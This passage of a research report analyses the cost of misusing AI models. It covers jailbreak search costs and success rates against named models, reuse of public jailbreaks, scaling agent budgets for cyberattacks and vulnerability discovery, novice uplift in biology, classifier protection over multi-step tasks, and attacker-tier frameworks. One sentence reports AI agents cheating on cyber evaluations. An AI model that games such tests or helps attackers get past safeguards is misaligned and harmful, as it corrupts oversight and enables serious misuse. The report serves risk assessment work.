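In the week of June 29, neither FAR.AI's random search nor its expert's candidates produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. AISI's researchers had developed one in six hours a few months earlier, though OpenAI may have fixed that weakness in between. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of work costs $3,000, well below FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for cases where its search finds nothing. A skilled attacker with another method may therefore pay much less.

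The 40-fold rise in attack time that AISI measured between two models six months apart came from tests of biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and showed that it varies by domain and by company. One model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones, a roughly 30-fold gap that is nearly as large as the six-month improvement. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours.

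AISI's comparison covers models released up to October 2025. The closest figure from 2026 is the six hours for GPT-5.5, which is no higher than the seven hours for the stronger of the two earlier models. A single result can't establish a trend, especially if the tests covered different domains, but it is a reason not to assume that another 40-fold rise followed.

### Comparing at the same budget

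Researchers often compare the success rates of attacks that made very different numbers of attempts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 published attacks the same number of calls to the target model and found that the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. For example, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, an attack directed by a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests with five calls per request, while Best-of-N, the sampling-based attack from the previous section, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%.

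Success also depends on the target model. With 100 calls to GPT-4o, the directed attack had a success rate of 85.0%, compared with only 54.5% for Best-of-N. An automated judge scored all of these results, so the percentages may be too high, but each comparison used the same judge.

He and colleagues count calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model because the two carry different risks. Every call to a commercial model gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and suspend the account, while calls to a model on the attacker's own computer don't. The most successful attack in the study needed only 3.9 target calls per request on average, but it made many calls to the attacker's model. Best-of-N needed 42.5 target calls but no other model. Account bans and rate limits therefore raise the cost of Best-of-N much more than that of the other attack, a difference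 that a single dollar figure doesn't show.

Comparisons between models also need to give attackers the same budget, which Gray Swan sets at one attempt. On requests for help with biological weapons, its attacks had a 2.9% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are comparable, but they don't show how well either model would withstand a thousand attempts.

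"One attempt" needs a definition, because an attacker can use a single message or a whole conversation. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% against GPT-5.4.

### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

All the prices so far are for finding a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has found takes far less money and time, which partly explains the 40-fold difference in AISI's comparison. Only the seven-hour attack in that comparison was new, and if its inventor had published it, the next person might have needed only minutes.

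If finding a universal jailbreak costs F and n people each spend r to apply it, the average cost per user is F/n + r. If the search costs $14,200 and 1,000 people use the result, each user's share of the search cost is $14.20. But if the finder posts the jailbreak online for free, everyone else pays only r, which may be little more than the price of an account.

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may be far beyond a novice's ability, but it keeps novices out only until an expert shares the jailbreak, which any number of them could then use. An estimate of how long a novice would need to develop a jailbreak therefore measures protection only against novices who work alone.

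Developers are more likely to notice a jailbreak when thousands of people share it. They can then patch it, and the next user needs a new one. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to last therefore has a reason to keep it secret. Against novices, the speed of patching may matter as much as the cost of finding the jailbreak.

Developers don't always patch known jailbreaks. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every domain tested. The cost of finding a jailbreak for that model was therefore already zero before its release. Developers also can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

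The industry has started to take ease of reuse into account. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on the scores security teams give software flaws. The system grades how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, alongside its scope and the capabilities it gives an attacker (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

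## Once past the safeguards, does more spending do more harm?

A jailbreak gets an attacker answers, but causing harm requires a result, such as a successful break-in or a finished substance, and the attacker has to pay for that separately. Extra attempts at a result help only if the attacker can tell which ones succeeded.

Suppose each run of a model produces a working result with probability p. An attacker who can recognise success needs 1/p runs on average, so

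expected cost ≈ (cost per run + cost per check) / p

An attacker who can't tell which runs succeeded gains nothing from extra ones. If each run succeeds with probability p, a candidate picked at random from a hundred runs also works with probability p.

In practice most attackers can check whether a candidate works, but checking takes time. If exactly one of a hundred candidates works, finding it by testing in random order takes about 50 tests on average. That is less than an hour if each test takes a minute, but nearly two years if each takes two weeks, however cheap the queries are.

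### Hacking, where software does the checking

Hacking is the favourable case for an attacker, because the attacker can see from the target software whether an attack worked. It is also where researchers have the best data on spending. They usually state budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They test agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps.

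In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An attempt with the full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

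More spending does increase success, but with steeply diminishing returns. An attacker with a thousand times the budget can afford only about ten more doublings. But anyone can afford $10, so a novice can pay for much of the range that AISI tested.

Letting one attempt run longer is also not always the best use of the money. AISI's partner in these tests, the security company Irregular, proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four benchmarks. Agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain length, starting separate sessions improved results more than continuing the old one. Again, an attacker who starts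 many sessions needs a cheap way to find the one that worked.

Larger budgets matter most for long attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a human expert would take. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability went from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14.

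AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 9.8.

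AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished it once in 10 attempts within 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

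These ranges are easier than real targets because the agent starts with access to an undefended network. The UK AI Security Institute also announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes may not reflect the skill the tasks were meant to test.

### What the money bought

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds the cost of turning a known Linux flaw into a working attack. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

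| Target | Cost of using the model | Outcome | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | a 27-year-old flaw that lets outsiders crash a machine, and several dozen other findings | the system crashes |
| FFmpeg | about $10,000 for several hundred runs | several important flaws | the program crashes |
| Linux, known flaw | under $2,000, in less than a day | full control of the computer | the attack runs |
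| HAWK signature scheme | about $100,000 | an attack that halves the effective key length | the attack runs on a small version |
| AES cipher, weakened version | about $100,000 | a known type of attack made 200 to 800 times faster | experts check the mathematics |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding the flaw is therefore closer to the $20,000 spent on the whole search. FAR.AI estimates that a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, a different model, costs $206, which suggests that getting past the safeguards can be a small part of the total cost.

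Automatic checking makes a thousand runs useful. A standard tool detects memory errors so reliably that all 112 flaws Anthropic reported in the Firefox browser, found by the earlier Opus 4.6, were real. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, where a program does something its designers didn't intend without crashing. People have to judge those one at a time, which limits how many runs are worth buying.

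More runs don't always help, even when an attacker can check perfectly whether each one worked. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. A better model can also help more than a bigger budget. In a test that started from known Firefox crashes, with some of the browser's protections removed, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 72.4% of trials, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6. An attacker using Opus 4.6 would have needed about 90 times as many attempts per success.

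To do harm with a flaw, the attacker still has to find a victim who runs the software, get in before somebody fixes the flaw, and do something damaging or profitable once inside. The prices in the table don't include these steps.

### Two results for $100,000 each

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but no product used it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK after 60 hours of work. One researcher supervised the model and gave it occasional guidance, mostly about managing the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

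For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK much less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The AES result cost about the same but was far harder to confirm. AES is the most widely used cipher, and the attack applies only to a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even against that version, the attack needs far too much computing to carry out. Mythos Preview found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack, by contrast, runs in a few hours on the smallest version of HAWK, so anyone can check whether it recovers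 a key.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), concludes that verification is now the bottleneck. He finds models good at producing real results but "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". An attacker with $100,000 and no experts could have used the HAWK result, but the AES result would have left them with a paper that might be wrong. Where checking is hard, a state programme's advantage therefore probably comes less from its query budget than from staff who can tell which answers are worth pursuing.

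### How much does feedback help?

Hacking might respond well to spending simply because models are good at code. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, isolated the effect of feedback. Six models could submit repeated answers on five benchmarks. In one condition the system told them whether each answer was right, and in the other it told them only that it had saved the answer.

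On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. On a set of software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

But this comparison understates how much it helps the person using the model to be able to check its answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, which assumes that someone could pick out the right one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no drop on the software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct answer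 kept it. A novice's biology questions are more like the medical questions than the software tasks.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the screen

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without instruction in a laboratory on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

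Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

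The trial also offers a rough test of whether more queries help. Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people chose how much to ask, and those who were struggling may have asked more. In the trial's records, people with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones about as often. Extra queries might be wasted because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice has little chance of noticing.

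Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had done. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

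The gap between the two trials' intervals is small, and the ratios measure different things. The most likely explanation for the difference in results is what each trial counted as success. In the computer-based trial, success was a correct answer, which is what a model produces, so a novice could get credit by copying one without understanding it. In the laboratory trial, people who had the answer still had to handle cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. AISI's study of novices' laboratory plans, which also found a large benefit, counted a written product as success too.

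Laboratory work gives feedback, but more slowly than programming does. For one task in the trial, participants could send off samples and get results within 24 hours, whereas a program can crash within seconds. Each laboratory test also uses materials and labour, and spending more on AI queries does not reduce these or the wait for results.

Both trials also show that people got less out of the models than they could have. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst case, since it predates better biology tools and leaves out systems that automate laboratory work. Their trial also used models from mid-2025, and current models are far better.

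### When every step has to work

Small losses in answer quality compound over a process with many steps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to estimate how much Anthropic's classifiers help when they weaken some answers without blocking all of them. They assumed that a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step after an answer as detailed as an unprotected model's, and a 50% chance after an answer with half the detail. In their bounty programme, even the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions, so they assumed that an attacker gets full detail at 60% of steps and half the detail at the other 40%.

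The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. For a single step, the drop from 95% to 77% hardly matters. For ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%. For 50 steps, it falls from 0.95^50 = 7.7% to 0.77^50, about two in a million, which is a reduction of roughly 36,000-fold. (Sharma and colleagues put it at about 100,000-fold, but theirs is the median of a simulation, not the average.)

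Almost all of this protection depends on two assumptions, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge are simplifications. One is that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that gives full detail at every step, while the other 40% get half the detail throughout. The average step still has a 77% chance of success, but the chance of finishing 50 steps is now 0.6 × 7.7% = 4.6%, so the classifiers reduce the danger by less than half. The large reduction therefore applies only to attackers without a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in the bounty programme, so the assumption suited that system then.

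The other assumption is that a failed step ends the process. Real novices can often notice a failure and try again. The table extends the 50-step example to attackers who can repeat a failed step, with the same answer quality on each try.

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of finishing, unprotected model | Chance of finishing, with classifiers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
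| 2 | 88% | 0.5% | 190-fold |
| 3 | 99.4% | 7.7% | 13-fold |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | almost none |

With unlimited tries, the classifiers would only add work. The attacker would need about 72 tries on average to complete the 50 steps, compared with 53 using an unprotected model. These averages assume a check after every step. If a mistake shows up only at the end, the attacker has to repeat the whole process, and the first row applies again.

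AISI's 32-step range shows that a long chain of steps gives little protection when an agent can see its own failures and retry. With a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries, an agent would finish 19% of the time. Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That is a small sample, but a 60% success rate without retries would require a 98.4% chance of success at every step.

Stronger agents that check their own work therefore weaken the argument wherever the work happens on a computer. That includes the planning and design stages of a biological project, where the trial participants lost much of what the models could offer. An agent's check is less reliable when it only rereads its own answer, as happened with the medical questions, and rereading cannot show whether a culture in a flask has survived. For physical steps, the argument holds until automated laboratories make attempts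 cheap, and even then each attempt takes as long as the biological process.

In every row of the table, the attacker gets a fully detailed answer to 60% of questions, so a safety test would find the same attack success rate. Yet the attacker's chance of finishing ranges from two in a million to 98%. In hacking, where retries cost a few dollars and the attacker can see from the target what worked, a developer should assume something close to the bottom row. For a novice in a laboratory, the top rows are more realistic, unless someone has found a universal jailbreak.

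## How do cyber and biosecurity analysts sort actors into tiers?

An attacker's ability to use a model's answer depends on their other skills and resources. Analysts were already sorting attackers by these before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Cyber analysts usually start with the attacker's skill, staff, time and money and then ask which attacks they could carry out, whereas biosecurity analysts usually start with an activity and then ask what anyone attempting it would need.

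### RAND's five operational capacities

The most precise cyber scheme comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND on how well AI companies must protect a model's weights. Weights are the model's learned parameters, and a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards. The report divides hacking operations into five operational capacities (OC).

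| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
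| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Actors in each tier can do everything that actors in lower tiers can, so an analyst can rank any two operations. RAND acknowledges that this reduces funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure to a single scale, and describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum.

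The tiers classify operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. OC2 includes capable hacker groups when they run untargeted or low-priority attacks. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built around these tiers. Its examples of groups behind OC2 phishing include Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence.

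The budgets understate the resources a state can use in an attack. A budget of $10 million split among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which may not cover much more than salaries. It can be enough because the state already has the tools and infrastructure. RAND points out that a state with such tools pays far less for one more attack than it would to build the capability from nothing.

Insiders fit the scale least well. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking expertise than a crime syndicate but already has access to the company's systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, so the defender's costs partly define this tier.

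To estimate what each tier can do, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and condensed their opinions into scores for 38 kinds of attack. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success against an average technology company, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state tiers. RAND then used the scores to choose the protections a company needs against each tier. These protections are defined less precisely than the attackers' budgets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the security level for OC2 only has to be "likely" to stop most such attackers, with no probability attached.

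What attackers in a given tier can steal also depends on the target. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same five tiers to the theft of research ideas. Their experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every tier, including amateurs, because an employee can reveal an idea in casual conversation but can't pass on terabytes of model weights that way.

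### Cyber schemes without price tags

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format that security teams use to exchange reports on attackers, separately records attributes that RAND combines. One field rates sophistication on seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, the levels range from using tools without understanding them to discovering and exploiting unknown flaws.

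A second STIX field records resource level as individual, club, contest, team, organisation or government. A contest is a short-lived collaboration that ends once the participants reach a single goal. An analyst can therefore describe a clumsy government or a brilliant individual, which RAND's scale doesn't allow. But these resource levels are mostly forms of organisation. The individual level implies an average person's resources, so STIX has no obvious place for someone working alone with a large budget.

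IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines its four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, specialist knowledge of control systems, and moderate resources and motivation. Level 4 assumes the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and high motivation. The owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each.

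The standard doesn't specify amounts of money. Its criteria for resources and skills rise together from level to level, so no level describes an attacker with extensive resources but only generic skills. Cheap repeated attempts make this combination more dangerous.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted actors into three groups by capability in its 2024 assessment *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The top group contains highly capable states. The middle group contains other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups. The lowest group contains less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists. The assessment forecast how much AI would help each group with tasks such as reconnaissance and phishing.

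That help can take two forms, which Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) separates in a matrix that sorts actors by expertise. An expertise upgrade might let a technical non-expert run a complete attack, or let a crime group break into well-defended targets. A scale upgrade might let the same crime group send tailored phishing messages in bulk. In the nine models that Murray and colleagues built, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more.

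### Biosecurity starts from the task

Money rarely separates dangerous actors from harmless ones in biosecurity. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots of all kinds in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars, more than RAND's OC4 budget, on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Yet the cult's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, as Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011) note in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*.

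*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, sets out a framework for deciding which new biological capabilities deserve the most concern. The framework has four factors: how easy the technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what it requires of an actor, and how well society could prevent or limit the damage. The requirements on the actor are access to expertise, access to resources, and an organisational footprint, which is roughly the staff and facilities the activity needs. An activity that one person with a small laboratory could manage causes more concern on this factor than one that needs a large organisation.

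To judge whether a particular group is dangerous, an analyst has to compare what the group has with what each activity requires, because the framework doesn't rank actors.

In a similar comparison, Suk and colleagues reviewed 27 assessments of how terrorists might exploit biological research, then asked experts at a workshop to score 20 activities. Each activity received 1 to 3 points for expertise and 1 to 3 for equipment, where 3 means the activity needs little of it. Multiplying the two scores gives a threat level from 1 to 9. The crudest activity scored 9, and 13 of the 20, mostly advanced genetic work, scored 1. Suk and colleagues concluded that policy debates paid too much attention to advanced research and too little to simple methods. This view fits the best-known successful attack by a group, in which the Rajneeshee cult made about 751 people ill in the United States in 1984 by contaminating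 salad bars.

The score measures how easily terrorists could carry out an activity and leaves out how many people it would harm, so a 9 is not necessarily worse than a 1. Multiplying the points for expertise and equipment is also somewhat arbitrary. An activity with medium barriers for both scores 2 × 2 = 4, while one with a low expertise barrier and a high equipment barrier scores 3 × 1 = 3. If the experts had added the points, the two would tie. The ranking also leaves out state programmes, for which most of these barriers are lower.

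In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that the danger of a fact depends on who learns it. A fact that is dangerous for a rogue state to know can be harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist, who may lack the money, time, equipment or practical skill to use it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, publishing an easily discovered fact gives them little, because they have probably found it already. If they are numerous and unsophisticated, publishing the same fact may remove an obstacle that many of them would never have overcome.

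States are best able to use a dangerous fact but are also most likely to know it already, while novices are least likely to know it but often can't use it. An answer therefore most helps someone who already has everything else they need, and neither budget nor skill level is enough to identify that person.

Lewis and colleagues apply this reasoning to decisions about publication. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their findings but withheld its genetic sequence. Past state programmes had found toxins impractical for causing mass casualties, and terrorists would have needed considerable sophistication to turn the sequence into a weapon. Lewis and colleagues therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. Withholding the sequence also kept most laboratories from working on treatments. When others finally tested the toxin, their results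 contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work.

| Scheme | What defines a tier | How analysts assign an actor | What the result helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND (cyber) | people, skill, time, budget and infrastructure | best fit for a single operation | which protections a company needs |
| STIX (cyber) | sophistication and resource level, separately | labels based on evidence about a known attacker | how to interpret and share threat reports |
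| IEC 62443 (cyber) | means, resources, skills and motivation | the owner chooses which attacker to withstand | how well to protect each zone of a plant |
| NCSC (cyber) | capability, including skills and resources | judgement by intelligence analysts | whom AI is likely to help, and with what |
| National Academies (biosecurity) | no fixed tiers; an activity's demands for expertise, resources and organisation | comparison of an actor's means with those demands | which capabilities deserve most concern |
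| Lewis and colleagues (biosecurity) | no fixed tiers; ability to discover information and to use it | estimate of who would learn a fact and what they lack | whether and how to publish |
| Suk and colleagues (biosecurity) | no actor tiers; an activity's expertise and equipment barriers | analysts assume a terrorist group | which research to worry about |

The biosecurity approach works better for a technology that changes only one of an attacker's limitations, because an analyst can lower the expertise requirement for an activity without changing the others. With a single scale like RAND's, the analyst has to move the whole tier or leave it where it is.

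### How money replaces skill

Each of RAND's scores describes a single operation, and RAND notes that someone is more likely to succeed when many try. If ten amateurs each have a 10% chance of success and act independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. This makes amateurs more dangerous as a group without making any of them more capable.

Cheap attempts within a single operation have a different effect. When p, the chance of success per attempt, is small, the formula for N attempts simplifies to approximately

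1 − e^(−pN)

Skill raises p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and money raises N, the number of attempts. Only their product matters. Suppose each attempt costs ten cents, and an expert succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a novice once in 10,000. An expert with $100 and a novice with $1,000 then both have a 63% chance of at least one success, so for this step the novice's extra money makes up for having less skill.

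FAR.AI's tests give a rough estimate of how many extra attempts it takes to make up for a lack of skill in finding jailbreaks. Its random search needed about 12 times as many candidates per success as its expert did against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests give no estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither the search nor the expert succeeded against them. Attackers can also replace skill with money only if they can recognise a success.

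Under RAND's budgets, an OC1 attacker could afford the $102 to $581 that FAR.AI estimates for the cases where the random search worked, but only with a toolkit that somebody else had built. FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum for the other cases is more than the OC2 budget but only 1.4% of the OC3 budget.

The same thing is happening with software flaws. In 2024, RAND gave OC1 a score of 1 for finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw, OC2 a 2, and OC3 a 4. It marked several kinds of attack as likely to change very rapidly, but not this one. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found several important flaws in FFmpeg for about $10,000, the entire budget of an OC2 operation. Anthropic's own staff ran that search, and finding a flaw is easier than using it against a company. Even so, one person can now buy part of what used to distinguish ten professionals from one.

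A tier defined by skill and one defined by budget therefore no longer include the same people. The AI company Magic's 2024 safety policy, for example, considers a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. On RAND's scale, this attacker has the time and money of OC3, the headcount of OC1, and probably no more skill than OC2.

Zhang proposes to avoid such conflicts by grading six attributes separately: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology might work alone in a shared university laboratory for one to six months with less than $1,000, while a group of five criminals might have $50,000 to $1 million but know less about their field and want results within a week. The researcher belongs in OC1 by budget but OC3 by time,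 and the reverse is true of the criminals. Real plots also suggest that attackers who take longer don't necessarily spend more. Half of the 272 terrorist cases in the United States with usable dates took more than about three months to plan, and most plots in the European data were cheap.

The separate grades describe people better but can't rank them, because six attributes with four or five grades each allow 12,500 combinations, and in most pairs neither attacker is stronger in every respect. Grading also takes judgement. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest grade for technical skill, but assigns the second-lowest, for people who run their own models. In practice, a developer would probably choose a few plausible profiles and test against those.

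### What stays scarce

Buying more attempts helps with only one of a project's requirements. Suppose a project needs an answer from a model, and everything else it needs comes together only 10% of the time. Raising the chance of getting the answer from 5% to 99% raises the project's chance of success from 0.5% to 9.9%. This is about a twentyfold increase, but more queries cannot raise the chance above 10%.

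Materials and equipment are one such limit. In Suk and colleagues' scoring, the 13 activities with a threat level of 1 have high barriers in both expertise and equipment. If AI completely removed the expertise barrier, their score would rise only from 1 to 3, far below 9. But the limits are not entirely separate. Lewis and colleagues warn that information can sometimes substitute for other resources, and they consider such information especially hazardous.

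AI is also unlikely to remove the expertise barrier completely, because part of expertise is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Zhang cites a typology of three forms. The first is tacit only because nobody has recorded it, and a model that has read enough might supply it. The second is physical skill, such as a feel for handling cells, and the third is knowledge held by a working group in its shared habits. Asking a model repeated questions helps much less with the second and third. According to Suk and colleagues, even virologists who know the experimental system find it difficult and slow to replicate a published synthesis of poliovirus.

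An attack can become harder to keep secret as the attacker makes more queries or involves more accomplices, because any of them can give the attacker away. The chance of exposure follows the same formula as the chance of success over repeated attempts. If each member of a group independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, a group of ten is exposed 18% of the time and a group of 100 is exposed 87% of the time. A state programme has legal cover at home, which a terrorist group can't buy, so it can survive many such leaks there.

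Organisation is the hardest of these to judge. Zhang reserves the top grade for institutions with 100 or more members, which can retain knowledge when individuals leave and pursue several lines of work at once. In hacking, AI agents can already do some of the work that RAND assigned to a team of professionals, so headcount may soon be as poor a guide to an attacker's capability as skill is. In a laboratory, however, somebody still has to order the materials, do the work by hand and keep it hidden.

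## Which tier carries most of the risk?

A tier's share of the risk depends on how many actors are in it and what each can do. Almost all individuals lack most of what a serious attack needs, but there are a great many of them. State programmes have nearly all of it, but they are few and seldom have a reason to attack.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of who would be behind a biological attack. They assume that actors' power, roughly their skill and resources, follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. To carry out an attack, an actor must complete N independent steps. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve that is near zero for weak actors, rises steeply over a middle range and levels off for strong ones.

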